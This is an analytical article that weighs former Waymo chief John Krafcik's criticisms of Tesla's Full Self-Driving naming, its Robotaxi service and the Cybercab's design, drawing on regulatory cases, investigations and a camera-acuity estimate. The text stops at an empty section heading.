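# John Krafcik's criticism of Tesla's Full Self-Driving and robotaxi claims

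## Who John Krafcik is and what Tesla sells

John Krafcik is an American car executive who ran Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, from 2015 to 2021. Since leaving, he has repeatedly criticised Tesla, Elon Musk's electric-car company, for selling driver assistance in terms that suggest autonomy. The dispute is about what qualifies as a self-driving car, a serious robotaxi (a taxi that drives itself) and a robotaxi service. Krafcik sets a demanding standard for each and says Tesla falls short. Musk replies that Waymo chose an expensive approach. On an April 2025 earnings call, Automotive World reported, he said a Tesla costs a fifth to a quarter as much as a Waymo car.

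### From car factories to Waymo

Krafcik trained as a mechanical engineer at Stanford and started work at NUMMI, a California factory that General Motors and Toyota ran together and that Tesla now owns. He then joined an MIT research programme on car manufacturing, where he introduced the term "lean production" for Toyota's method of keeping little stock on hand and correcting defects quickly. According to Electrek's *Former Waymo CEO on Tesla’s robotaxi launch*, he spent 14 years at Ford, where he was chief engineer of two large SUVs, the Expedition and the Lincoln Navigator. Rivian's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) gives the dates of his later jobs. He joined Hyundai Motor America in 2004 and was its chief executive from November 2008 to December 2013, then joined the car-pricing website TrueCar in April 2014. He moved into self-driving in September 2015, when he joined Waymo after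 some three decades of designing, building and selling ordinary cars. He left in May 2021 and stayed on as a consultant for another year.

Krafcik did not found Waymo, though some outlets call him its founder, including Electrek in *Waymo founder* (2025) and *Waymo founder John Krafcik* (2026). WHYY's *Exec who helped steer Google’s self-driving cars steps down* recounts that Google hired Chris Urmson from Carnegie Mellon University in 2009 to direct what was then a secret project. Google brought in Krafcik years later to oversee it. In his farewell email, in *Capstone of my career* (2021), Krafcik wrote of five and a half years "leading this team", and his two successors thanked him for the distance covered "since you first joined the team". The error is understandable because the project became a separate company named Waymo in December 2016, while he was leading it. But calling him the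 founder credits him with inventing technology that he inherited and suggests a founder's shareholding, for which there is no evidence.

### His interests

Since July 2023, Krafcik has sat on the board of Rivian, which makes electric pickups and SUVs and competes with Tesla. His current term runs to 2027. Rivian paid him $309,001 for 2025, three quarters of it in stock, and in April 2026 counted him as owning 60,756 shares, including 16,812 about to vest. At about $13.77 a share, the price Rivian used for its June 2025 stock award, that holding would be worth roughly $840,000. He also advises robotics start-ups, including Bedrock Robotics, according to *John Krafcik*, a speaker biography from CES, the technology show held in Las Vegas in January 2026.

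His consultancy with Waymo ended in May 2022. It is unclear whether he kept any equity in the company, and Rivian's filing covers only his Rivian stock. He clearly still identifies with Waymo. *Elon Musk should be accountable for 'broken promises'* (Mulach, 2026) reproduces remarks from January 2026 in which he "proudly" counted Waymo among the few survivors of the industry's hype cycle and spoke of what "we" had known at the time. If Tesla's cheaper method worked, his main professional achievement would look less impressive, regardless of what he owns.

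None of this refutes anything Krafcik has said, but his stake is a reason to give his word less weight, because he might have said the same things had they been false. How much this matters depends on how far a claim relies on his word. Anyone can check without his help whether a Tesla employee was sitting in a taxi in Austin in August 2025. His stake matters more for his opinion that highways are harder for a driverless vehicle than city streets, which rests partly on experience inside Waymo that outsiders can't inspect. The same caution applies to Musk, whose stake in Tesla is far larger. A stake can also affect what a speaker leaves out. Someone who heard only Krafcik's comparison of the two companies might not learn that the US road-safety regulator has investigated incidents involving Waymo's cars as well as Tesla's, as Mulach pointed out.

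In January 2021, two and a half years before he joined Rivian's board, Krafcik told the German business magazine *Manager Magazin* that nobody could keep improving a driver-assistance system until it would "magically jump to a fully autonomous driving system". The Star's *Tesla’s Autopilot won’t achieve full autonomy, Waymo CEO says* (2021) carried the remark in English. His seat on Rivian's board therefore can't be the origin of his view. But he was running Waymo at the time, which gave him a stronger motive to criticize Tesla than he has today, so there is no disinterested period to compare with.

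Rivian's plans have since made the conflict more direct. In 2026 its chief executive, RJ Scaringe, told a conference in Anaheim that the company would ship supervised driving from starting point to destination later that year, and that it would be "very similar to Tesla's FSD". FSD is Full Self-Driving, Tesla's name for its most capable driving software. The Next Web's *Rivian CEO says supervised point-to-point self-driving will arrive this year* (2026) lists Rivian's package at $2,500 once or $49.99 a month, compared with $8,000 or $99 a month for Tesla's. At the time of the speech, Rivian had not shipped its system or shown it publicly in an uncontrolled setting. Scaringe planned to follow it with driving that lets the owner look away from the road in 2027 and paid robotaxi rides with Uber in 2028.

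Krafcik thus helps govern a company that intends to undercut the product he criticises. His technical argument matches Rivian's sales pitch. In December 2025, Rivian announced that future versions of its R2 SUV would carry lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. *Rivian CEO says the EV maker’s new large driving model* (Grzelewski, 2025) quoted a Rivian engineering executive who called radar and lidar "critical" for rare and difficult situations. Less than a month later, Krafcik told *Automotive News* that Tesla's cameras were not enough. He had defended lidar for years at Waymo, so the timing proves little, but it is relevant to weighing his criticism.

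Rivian calls its package "Autonomy+", but the point-to-point driving planned for 2026 needs a human watching the road throughout. If Krafcik faults Tesla for using the language of autonomy to describe a supervised system, an even standard would subject Rivian's product name to some of the same criticism.

### Who is driving: the SAE levels

SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 0 the car at most warns the driver or intervenes for a moment. A Level 1 system controls either steering or speed, and a Level 2 system controls both while a human supervises. At Level 3 the human may look away under set conditions but must take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no human fallback within its operational domain, which is the places, hours, speeds and weather its makers allow it to drive in. A Level 5 system would be able to drive in any conditions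 a competent human driver could handle.

Suppose a nurse is going home by car after a late shift, five miles across a city. Halfway there, a cyclist swerves around a parked van, and near the end the car enters thick fog.

In a Level 2 car, the nurse sits behind the wheel and watches the road for the whole trip while the software steers, stops at red lights and makes the turns. If the software doesn't brake for the cyclist, she has to. She can't count on an alarm, because the software may never have detected the cyclist. When the fog comes, she decides whether to go on. If the car hits someone, the law will generally treat her as the driver, although a court may put part of the blame on the manufacturer.

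The passenger in a Level 4 taxi can sleep on the back seat. Nobody in the car or in a remote office has to watch the road to keep the passenger safe, and the system alone has to brake for a cyclist. Remote staff may suggest a route around roadworks to a stopped car, but the car still does the driving. If fog puts the car outside its operational domain, it has to bring itself to a safe stop without the passenger's help. The companies that built and run the system, not the passenger, are responsible for bad driving, and local law determines how they share that responsibility.

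If the cyclist never swerves and the fog never comes, the two trips look identical from the pavement. A smooth ride, or a video of a hundred smooth rides, can't show by itself which level a car has reached, because the level depends on who would have had to act if something had gone wrong. Much of the argument between Krafcik and Tesla's defenders concerns this point.

The levels also help readers interpret company timetables. The Next Web reported that Rivian plans commercial robotaxis for 2028 and that Scaringe is aiming for Level 4 by 2030. A taxi with nobody supervising it is at Level 4 by definition, so the two targets conflict unless the 2030 date refers only to privately owned cars.

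### Three Tesla products

Tesla's product names can be confusing because the company and its critics use "self-driving" and "robotaxi" for several things. However, Tesla listed progress on FSD Supervised, the launch of the Robotaxi service and the first production lines for the Cybercab as separate achievements in a post on its results for the last quarter of 2025.

FSD (Supervised) is software for Tesla owners that steers, brakes and accelerates on city streets and highways. The owner remains the driver and must be ready to take control at any moment, so it is a Level 2 system.

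Robotaxi, with a capital R, is Tesla's brand name for a ride service in which the customer pays for a trip and does none of the driving. Tesla opened the service in Austin in June 2025, with employees riding in the cars, and has since expanded it. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla makes another joke of its Robotaxi geofence expansion*, counted 34 cars for the enlarged Houston service area that October. By comparison, Waymo was already giving more than 400,000 driverless rides a week in January 2026, according to Mulach. Whether a given Robotaxi ride is driverless depends on whether anybody, in the car or remotely, was supervising it, which the brand name doesn't indicate.

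The Cybercab is a two-seat car. Musk presented the prototype in October 2024, and Seipel reported that it had no steering wheel or pedals and would cost $30,000 (*Elon Musk unveils Tesla's Cybercab*, 2024). By September 2026 it was carrying passengers in Austin under limited conditions. One rider told Lambert that a ten-minute trip had taken seventy minutes because the car could not yet use highways (*Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, 2026). Tesla also plans to sell Cybercabs to the public, possibly before the end of 2026. FSD as Tesla sells it today relies on an owner who can take over, which is impossible without a wheel or pedals. A private Cybercab would therefore be useless unless it could drive itself, which is why Dow was scornful of the plan (*Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering wheel*, 2026).

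The three products overlap, since a Cybercab can work in the Robotaxi service and all of Tesla's cars rely on cameras, while Waymo also uses lidar and radar. But evidence about one product often doesn't apply to another. If a Cybercab crosses Austin unsupervised, the owner of a Model Y in Ohio must still watch the road, and that owner's duty doesn't show that the Austin ride needed a supervisor. Krafcik has criticised all three products, at different times and on different grounds, so each remark has to be matched to the product it was about, as it was at the time.

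### What he said, and when

The record of his criticism since he left Waymo consists of press quotations: an email to one outlet, answers in interviews, and single sentences that reporters picked out. His March 2025 interview appeared in German in *Manager Magazin*, so the English wording in The Autopian's *Former Waymo Head Doesn't Think Tesla Is Close To Ready* is a translation and may differ from what he said. One passage closely matches an English email he had sent to Business Insider five months earlier, which is some evidence that the translation is accurate. Reporters have also made his claims sound stronger than they were. Electrek wrote in 2026 that he had predicted Tesla would "fake" its robotaxi launch, but in the interview he said only that there are "many ways" to fake such a service.

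His main remarks are these, beginning with the one from his time at Waymo. The January 2026 interview appears to be the latest.

- January 2021: he tells *Manager Magazin* that driver assistance will not grow step by step into full autonomy.
- October 2024: the day after the Cybercab's unveiling, he writes to Business Insider that a company serious about safe robotaxis would build something quite different.
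- March 2025: he tells *Manager Magazin* what a serious robotaxi needs and how a company could fake a robotaxi service.
- April 2025: he hits back after Musk calls Waymo's cars too expensive, in an exchange that Automotive World covered.
- August 2025: he says that he is still waiting for Tesla to launch a robotaxi, and that a car with an employee inside isn't one, as quoted in The Drive's *“Let Me Know When Tesla Launches a Robotaxi,” Says Ex-Waymo CEO*.
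- January 2026: he tells *Automotive News* that Musk should answer for "a decade of broken promises" and that Tesla's camera-only cars are short-sighted.

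## Does "Full Self-Driving" mislead when a driver must supervise?

In March 2025, Krafcik told Business Insider that Tesla was "a car company with a driver-assist system", in an interview that Teslarati's *Ex-Waymo CEO dismisses Tesla, Cybercab* quotes at length. In January 2026, he called Musk's statements about that system "a decade of broken promises" and said he believed there should be "some accountability", but he didn't say who should hold Musk to account, or how. In the same interview, Mulach reports, he said assisted driving systems were "getting much better and I really like that". He had earlier called Tesla's own system "really good". His complaint is therefore about what Tesla claims for its software, and improving the software wouldn't resolve it unless owners could stop watching the road.

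Krafcik doesn't appear to have commented publicly on the name "Full Self-Driving" itself. The nearest thing is a decision Waymo announced in January 2021, while he was chief executive, to stop calling its technology "self-driving" and say "fully autonomous" instead. Waymo explained that some carmakers used "self-driving" inaccurately, and that the false impression could lead people to take risks such as letting go of the wheel. It named no carmaker. Any argument about the name on Krafcik's behalf is a reconstruction from that decision and his later remarks. It would run roughly like this:

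1. People take "self-driving" to mean that nobody needs to watch the road.
2. The FSD that Tesla sells to owners needs constant supervision.
3. So the name, together with Musk's promises, gives people a false belief about the car.
4. That belief makes drivers less attentive, or leads buyers to pay for something they don't get.

### The broken promises

In October 2016 Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In April 2019 he said more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020. Neither happened. In July 2025 he told investors that Tesla would "probably" have autonomous ride-hailing for "about half the population of the US" by the end of that year. Almost a year later the fleet had 59 cars in three Texas cities, according to a news report by Kara Carlson. A commenter copied the report into *Tesla's Not-A-Robotaxi Service* (2026),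 a post on DSHR's Blog. The blog is openly hostile to Musk, but much of what it reproduces is other people's reporting.

The same comments include a New York Times count of 602 goals that Musk set across all his companies over 15 years. He did what he said, when he said, about 19% of the time, and was late or failed to deliver about 35% of the time. Most of the rest were too vague to judge or not yet due. Among the goals with a clear outcome, he met roughly one in three on time. The count isn't specific to self-driving, so it is more useful for judging Musk's dates in general than for judging FSD.

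In October 2026, Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, told investors that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, the latest date Tesla has given. Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* that Elluswamy was describing owners adding their cars to the fleet that Tesla manages. Such a car would drive itself only where the Robotaxi service already runs.

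Tesla has charged customers for FSD since 2016, while Musk described a car that would soon need no driver, so "promise" seems a fair word for what those buyers were told. A missed forecast isn't always a broken promise, though, and the July 2025 forecast was hedged.

In the January 2026 interview, Krafcik called it "silly" to think that people would have personal robotaxis in their driveways within two years. That forecast may turn out to be wrong if Tesla keeps to its 2027 date, depending on whether a car that drives itself only inside Tesla's zones counts as a personal robotaxi.

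### What "self-driving" means

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith has defended the first premise most directly. His paper *"Self-Driving" Means Self-Driving* argues that developers, including Tesla, and regulators broadly agree that the term correctly applies only to a system whose user doesn't need to pay attention. Such a consensus answers the objection that critics are holding Tesla to a private definition.

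European regulators have since used "self-driving" in the same way. When the Dutch authority approved FSD in April 2026, it stated that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

But agreement among specialists doesn't establish what ordinary car buyers understand. Waymo's decision to stop using "self-driving" is mixed evidence. Waymo assumed that the public took the term to mean a car that needs no driver, which supports the premise. However, it dropped the term because other companies were using it more loosely, which suggests that the meaning was already less settled than Smith's consensus implies. Waymo also had a commercial reason to separate its product from Tesla's.

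Full Self-Driving still needs a driver to supervise it. In 2026 Waymo asked California's Public Utilities Commission, which licenses ride services, to bar services that use such Level 2 systems from calling themselves "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Tesla called the proposal "wholly unnecessary", arguing that the state's advertising laws already covered misleading marketing.

### Whether owners must still watch the road

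Tesla and its critics agree on the second premise. In the same proceeding, Tesla argued that its cars running FSD (Supervised) were not autonomous vehicles under California law. Tesla still sells the product under that name on its American website, where it tells customers that the car drives under their active supervision.

Version 15, the newest Full Self-Driving software, reached its first American customers in late November 2026. According to *FSD 15 ist da* (Schock, 2026), Musk says the same version runs in Tesla's robotaxis, but the release notes don't mention autonomous driving and customers' cars still need a driver.

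Musk's remark gives Tesla a better defence than it had a few years ago. If the same software can carry passengers unsupervised in Austin, perhaps "self-driving" describes it accurately and the owner's supervision is only a precaution. But success in Austin doesn't show that owners can look away, because the robotaxis drive in easier conditions. Lambert describes them as operating in small zones, on low-speed routes and largely off highways, while Tesla advertises the owner's version as able to drive "almost anywhere".

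Some evidence also suggests that supervision matters in practice. Volunteers who report their drives to the website FSD Tracker had logged more than 344,000 miles with version 14, according to figures quoted on DSHR's Blog. They recorded a critical disengagement, meaning that the driver took over to prevent a serious incident, about once every 1,996 miles. Volunteers aren't a random sample, some of them surely take over when they don't need to, and a disengagement is not a crash. The figures also predate version 15. Still, at that rate, someone who drives 30 miles a day would have a critical disengagement about every two months.

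### From the name to a false belief

The best-known test of names concerns Tesla's older brand, Autopilot. In 2019 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American car insurers, published a survey of more than 2,000 drivers. The institute told them the names of five Level 2 systems, but not who made the systems or what they did. Forty-eight per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using Autopilot, compared with 33% or less for each of the other four systems. Six per cent thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

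So a name alone can shift what people believe, at least when they know nothing else. Two things limit how far this applies to FSD. First, the survey didn't test "Full Self-Driving", with or without "Supervised". That name sounds like a stronger claim than "Autopilot", so a larger effect wouldn't be surprising, but this is a guess. Second, owners know much more than the name. They have read warnings on the car's screen and have probably had to take over from the software, so a false belief that is common among people who don't know the product could be rare among its users.

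Tesla's main reply is to point to the word "Supervised" in the product's name, and there is a reasonable case for it. A learner is still driving the car when an instructor in the passenger seat is watching and may grab the wheel. By analogy, a car can drive itself while a person supervises it.

The word "Full" is the weak point, because watching the road for hazards is part of driving and FSD leaves the final responsibility for it to the human. Germany's transport ministry made essentially this objection in October 2026, when it called the name misleading even with "Supervised" included because the system doesn't take over the full driving task. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla had offered the ministry a new name, "Tesla Assisted Driving", during talks in September, and that Germany was backing EU-wide approval of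 the system in return. Tesla therefore had a strong reason to change the name in Europe whether or not it accepted the criticism, and it kept the old name in the United States.

### The California case

California's Department of Motor Vehicles has tested the third premise in a legal proceeding, accusing Tesla of advertising cars as if they could drive autonomously when they couldn't. The advertising, which began in May 2021, used the labels "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and described trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The department dates its accusations to November 2023, although press reports put them in 2022. Tesla later replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

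An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025 and found that both labels were misleading and broke state law. The judge wrote that the Autopilot branding followed "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, 2026). The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to manufacture and sell cars in the state.

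On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted the findings but reduced the penalty (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of the word "Autopilot" before the sales suspension would take effect.

Tesla ended Autopilot in the United States in January. On 17 February 2026, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had done enough to avoid both suspensions. It noted that Tesla's earlier change to the FSD name had already made clear that a driver must supervise.

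The finding in this case concerned "Full Self-Driving Capability", a label Tesla had already dropped, and the DMV has accepted its replacement, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Critics go too far when they cite the case as proof that the new name is unlawful. California and Germany thus disagree about whether adding "Supervised" fixes the problem.

Tesla is also contesting the finding in court. In a complaint dated 13 February 2026, it asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the DMV's order, which it said "wrongfully and baselessly" branded it a false advertiser (Konnath 2026, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*). It is unclear whether the court has ruled on the request. Tesla argues, among other things, that the DMV never proved that consumers were confused, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false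 advertising ruling*. That is a fair point about evidence, because a judge can decide that words are likely to mislead without measuring how many people they misled, while the reconstructed argument depends on people having actually held the false belief.

The complaint has the same date as the filing in which Tesla told the Public Utilities Commission that existing advertising law made Waymo's proposed ban unnecessary. The two positions are consistent, since a company can accept a law and deny breaking it. But Tesla's assurance to the commission would look weaker if Tesla overturned the main case in which California applied such a law to it.

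Buyers have separately sued Tesla, mainly over a claim on its website that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. Tesla denies misleading anyone. But in January 2025, Musk told investors that Tesla would have to replace the computers in older cars whose owners had bought FSD.

A federal judge allowed thousands of California customers to sue together. In October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out that order, ruling that the plaintiffs couldn't show that every buyer had seen the hardware claim, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The court didn't decide whether the claim was false. The drivers have since asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*. The difficulty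 of proving what buyers saw applies less to the name "Full Self-Driving", because every buyer has seen it.

### From a false belief to inattention

The fourth premise makes two claims, and the one about buyers is better supported. A customer can know that the car needs watching today and still have paid thousands of dollars because Musk said it soon wouldn't. Neither the word "Supervised" nor a warning on the screen helps someone who bought before Tesla added the word.

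The claim about inattentive drivers is harder to support. In a 2022 Insurance Institute for Highway Safety survey of about 600 regular users of three Level 2 systems, 53% of General Motors' Super Cruise users were comfortable treating their car as self-driving, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist. The survey relied on users' own reports rather than observed behaviour, and it also didn't cover FSD. But Super Cruise had the highest share even though its name doesn't refer to self-driving. The system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved roads, so its design may matter more than its name.

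Experience with the system probably affects drivers' attention too. If FSD goes two months between serious mistakes, an owner may stop watching carefully, whatever the system is called. To isolate the effect of the name, researchers would have to give drivers the same system under different names and measure where they look. Europe's renaming comes close to such an experiment, but the version Dutch regulators approved is also more restrictive than the American one.

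Tesla addresses the worry about attention with a cabin camera that checks whether drivers are watching the road. The car warns those who aren't, and they can lose access to the feature after repeated lapses. This is a better safeguard than a word in the product's name because it works during the drive. But Musk undercut it in December 2025 when he said that a new version of FSD would let drivers text, depending on the traffic around them. Hearing that from Tesla's chief executive would give a driver more reason than the name does to think looking down is acceptable.

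Tesla says on its website that FSD is "7x safer" than human drivers. The comparison is with an estimated US average, according to a footnote. If it were sound, it would be evidence against the claim that the name makes drivers dangerously careless. Critics quoted on DSHR's Blog allege that it is unsound because Tesla counts only crashes severe enough to set off airbags or similar restraints, while the national average includes minor ones, and because the average American car is older and lacks modern safety equipment. The figure also describes software and an attentive human working together, so it can't show how safe either would be alone.

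The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has two main investigations into FSD. It opened one in October 2025, covering an estimated 2.88 million vehicles, after reports that cars with FSD engaged had broken traffic laws, for example by running red lights. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla it would assess how well FSD detects and responds to signals, signs and lane markings. It later gave Tesla until 13 April 2026 to supply part of the information. NHTSA's conclusions, if any, are not known.

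The other investigation began in 2024 and concerns glare, airborne dust and other conditions that degrade the cameras' view. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes* reports that the investigation covers nine crashes and that a Tesla software update might have prevented three of them. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its view was impaired or alerted the driver only immediately before impact.

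Neither investigation is about the name "Full Self-Driving." Software that runs a red light would still do so if it were called "Tesla Assisted Driving," and crash reports rarely include what the driver believed. The public often can't see even the basic facts. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes federal records with much of the useful detail redacted. The visibility crashes do show why a false belief would be dangerous, since a driver who expects the car to warn them when they need to take over may get that warning too late to act.

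When NHTSA closed an earlier investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it wrote that the name could lead drivers to think the system was more capable than it was and to trust it too much. It added that other carmakers generally used more cautious words such as "assist". The agency reached this judgement after reviewing hundreds of crashes, but it did not measure the name's effect.

### Other carmakers' names

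The argument applies to any supervised system whose name implies that the car drives itself, including Rivian's "Autonomy+". That name is close to the term Waymo chose in 2021 because it thought "self-driving" had been spoiled. Rivian might reply that its name, with the plus sign, is vaguer than "Full Self-Driving", and that it hasn't spent ten years promising customers a car that needs no driver, but these replies only weaken the criticism.

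The names "ProPILOT Assist" and "Tesla Assisted Driving" don't mislead, because they indicate that the system is helping a human driver. "Super Cruise" doesn't indicate who is driving, so its name can't explain why so many of its users were comfortable treating it as self-driving. A regulator worried about inattention would have to look at how that system behaves and how General Motors advertises it. The regulator would have to do the same for Tesla in Europe, where Lambert found that Tesla still promised driving "almost anywhere" on the renamed product's German page and ended the page with a section headed "The future is autonomous".

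## What a serious robotaxi needs: the Cybercab and the case against cameras alone

Krafcik's objections to the Cybercab concern hardware more than names, and most of them can be compared with the car Tesla now builds.

### What Tesla showed in October 2024

Musk presented the Cybercab on 10 October 2024 at a film studio in Burbank, California, arriving on stage in one of the prototypes. Fortune reported that Tesla had 20 of them there. Musk said that people would be able to buy one for under $30,000 and that it would arrive "before 2027", but admitted he was "a little optimistic with time frames". He argued that because private cars sit idle most of the time, one that could work as a taxi might be used, and be worth, five or ten times as much.

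Musk didn't explain how Tesla would go from driver assistance to a car that drives itself. He also didn't address regulation or whether Tesla would own and operate the taxis, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Stratechery's *Elon Dreams and Bitter Lessons*.

Krafcik's emailed reaction appeared the next day in Business Insider's *Ex-Waymo CEO is not impressed by Tesla's Robotaxi* (2024). He called the event "the automotive industry version" of Donald Trump's 2016 remark that he could shoot somebody on Fifth Avenue without losing voters. Krafcik presumably meant that Musk's admirers would accept anything Musk put on a stage. Investors were less forgiving, and Tesla's shares fell by as much as 10% that morning.

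The comparison is an insult rather than an argument, but Krafcik also made an engineering claim in the email. If a company were serious about a "safe and accessible Robotaxi business", he wrote, "it would look nothing like what was shown, or said, last night".

### What Krafcik asked for

The email and his March 2025 interview, which The Autopian quoted in English, give three requirements for a serious robotaxi:

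- It has sensors on the roof, sides and corners. Krafcik justified this only as putting safety first, but the likely reason is simple. A roof sensor can see over a parked car to a child behind it, and a corner sensor can see into a side street before the rest of the car pulls out.
- It can clean and dry those sensors, for example with wipers and compressed-air nozzles. An empty taxi has nobody on board to wipe a lens.
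- It has a fairly tall body. Krafcik thought the Cybercab's low seats would be difficult for elderly and disabled passengers, and that a low coupe is awkward for anyone to get in and out of.

Krafcik's list doesn't include lidar. Electrek pointed out at the time that he was criticising where Tesla put its sensors and how it kept them clean, not necessarily its choice of cameras. The Autopian's summary of the interview adds redundant sensors to the list, but the passages it quotes don't mention them.

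### The car Tesla built

Tesla confirmed on 23 April 2026 that the Cybercab had entered production, according to Teslarati's *Tesla confirms Cybercab with no steering wheel enters production* (2026). Tesla opened Cybercab rides to the public in Austin in early September. In *Tesla Launches Its Self-Driving Cybercab Right On Time (Sort Of)*, Jewiss (2026) judged the launch on schedule, though private buyers were still waiting.

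*Tesla Cybercab Roundup* (Alvarez, 2026) lists eight exterior cameras on the production car: two on the windscreen, one in each door pillar, one on each front fender, one on the front bumper and one at the rear. They cover the sides and, roughly, the front corners, but none is on the roof. The car is only 55.4 inches tall, according to Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (2026). This is about nine inches lower than a Model Y, so none of its cameras can see over a typical parked SUV. Drivers of low sports cars can't see over one either, and they are legally allowed to drive, so the missing roof sensor is a disadvantage but doesn't prove that the car is unsafe.

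Tesla has done much more about keeping cameras clean. According to Teslarati, owners of its other cars often have to wipe the lenses by hand. Factory footage from March 2026 showed washers spraying the Cybercab's side, door-pillar and rear cameras, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Cybercab Camera Washers Caught in Action at Giga Texas* (2026). Tesla has also fitted washers to the rear and side cameras of its newest Model Y taxis, according to TeslaMagz's *New Tesla Model Y Robotaxis add full camera cleaning hardware*.

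The evidence on drying is less direct. Tesla's *Cybercab 2026+ Emergency Response Guide* (2026), for rescue crews, describes a canister of pressurised air between the rear wheels, with hoses running through the car. It doesn't give the purpose, but blowing water off lenses is an obvious possibility. The cabin fans can also keep running when the climate control appears to be off, to help keep the cameras' view clear. Krafcik was right that a driverless car needs such equipment, but that is now a weak criticism of the Cybercab.

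Tesla did not raise the body. The door sill is 16.3 inches off the ground, and the doors open automatically, swinging outward and upward. Tesla argues that the low seat helps some disabled passengers because it is close to the height of a wheelchair, which makes transferring easier. That is a fair answer for people who can transfer, but the car can't carry anyone who has to stay in a wheelchair, and an elderly passenger with bad knees still has to get up from a low seat. The boot holds one small folded wheelchair, which somebody has to lift in.

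In July 2026, a Tesla policy adviser told a hearing in Washington, DC, that the company was developing a separate driverless vehicle for wheelchair users. IT之家's *特斯拉正开发轮椅无障碍自动驾驶汽车* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying a *Wired* report, adds that no American robotaxi company could yet carry wheelchair users in all of its driverless vehicles. Waymo, Krafcik's example of a serious company, therefore doesn't fully meet the "accessible" half of his standard either.

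*Tesla's Head Designer Hints Robotaxi Could Get Additional Form Factors* (Stumpf, 2024) reports that Tesla gave the Cybercab two seats because most ride-hailing trips carry one or two people. Leaving out the back seats saves money and makes room for luggage, and larger groups can take another Tesla. Stumpf also notes that American disability law would require Tesla only to offer "equivalent service" to passengers who can't use a Cybercab, but the planned 20-seat Robovan would itself have to be accessible.

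Cost explains much of the rest of the design. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla assembles the car in modules that workers can build in parallel, which the company believes could cut production costs by up to half. Musk expected to sell at least two million a year. The body panels are moulded plastic that needs no paint shop, and the low, smooth shape reduces drag, which saves electricity. A tall body with sensors on the roof would lose some of that saving.

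A company serious about robotaxis could reasonably make these choices. Krafcik took the car's shape as a sign that Tesla wasn't serious, but that inference looks weak now that the car is in production and carries members of the public. His narrower complaint, that the design gives up accessibility and sensor height, still holds.

### Would the cameras fail an eye test?

In a January 2026 interview quoted by Electrek, Krafcik described a car with seven 5-megapixel cameras, only one of which has a narrow view. He said the others spread their pixels so widely that their effective vision is "more like 20/60 or 20/70", and that they "wouldn't even pass a DMV vision test". The car "could be a Tesla could be any car", according to a transcript fragment in Car Curious' *Ex-Waymo CEO Krafcik on autonomy; Ford eyes-off driving* (2026).

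A person with 20/60 vision has to be within 20 feet to read a letter that someone with normal sight can read from 60 feet. A person with 20/20 vision can distinguish details about one arcminute apart, which is a sixtieth of a degree. A camera needs about 60 pixels per degree to match that.

Krafcik gave no sensor widths or viewing angles, so checking his figures requires assumptions. A 5-megapixel sensor might be about 2,900 pixels wide. If the lens spreads those pixels evenly over θ degrees, the camera has 2,900/θ pixels per degree, and its acuity is roughly 20/(0.41 × θ). California and most other American states use 20/40 as the standard for an ordinary licence.

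| Angle covered | Pixels per degree | Approximate acuity | Meets 20/40? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50° | 58 | 20/21 | Yes |
| 90° | 32 | 20/37 | Yes |
| 120° | 24 | 20/50 | No |
| 145° | 20 | 20/60 | No |
| 170° | 17 | 20/70 | No |

On these assumptions, any camera that covers more than about 97 degrees fails the eye test. Krafcik is therefore right about very wide cameras, but whether all but one of Tesla's cameras fail depends on their exact angles. His range of 20/60 to 20/70 looks somewhat harsh for a 120-degree lens, but it might be fair in practice because lens blur and the colour filter over the sensor also reduce detail. A further loss of 17% to 29% would bring the 120-degree camera into his range.

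The difference matters at a distance. A pedestrian half a metre wide and 100 metres away would be about 17 pixels across in the 50-degree camera's image and about 7 in the 120-degree one's. Software can get some information from 7 pixels, but it has less to use if the person is turning towards the road or partly hidden.

However, acuity is a poor measure of how well a car sees. People have 20/20 vision only at the centre of their gaze, and it falls off steeply within a few degrees. A Cybercab's cameras cover many directions at once and don't get tired. But an eye chart is still, well lit and printed in black on white, so it doesn't test how well a camera detects faint objects or handles darkness, glare or fast movement. A camera with 20/20 acuity could still be useless against a low sun. NHTSA's investigation of FSD crashes in glare and dust is more relevant to safety than the pixel count.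 Some states license people who miss the 20/40 standard, with restrictions such as driving only in daylight.

Low acuity is also a reason to add pixels or cameras, and only indirectly a reason to add lidar. In the same interview, Krafcik, who sits on Rivian's board, apparently praised the company for having "more megapixels than any other car".

### Why highways may be harder

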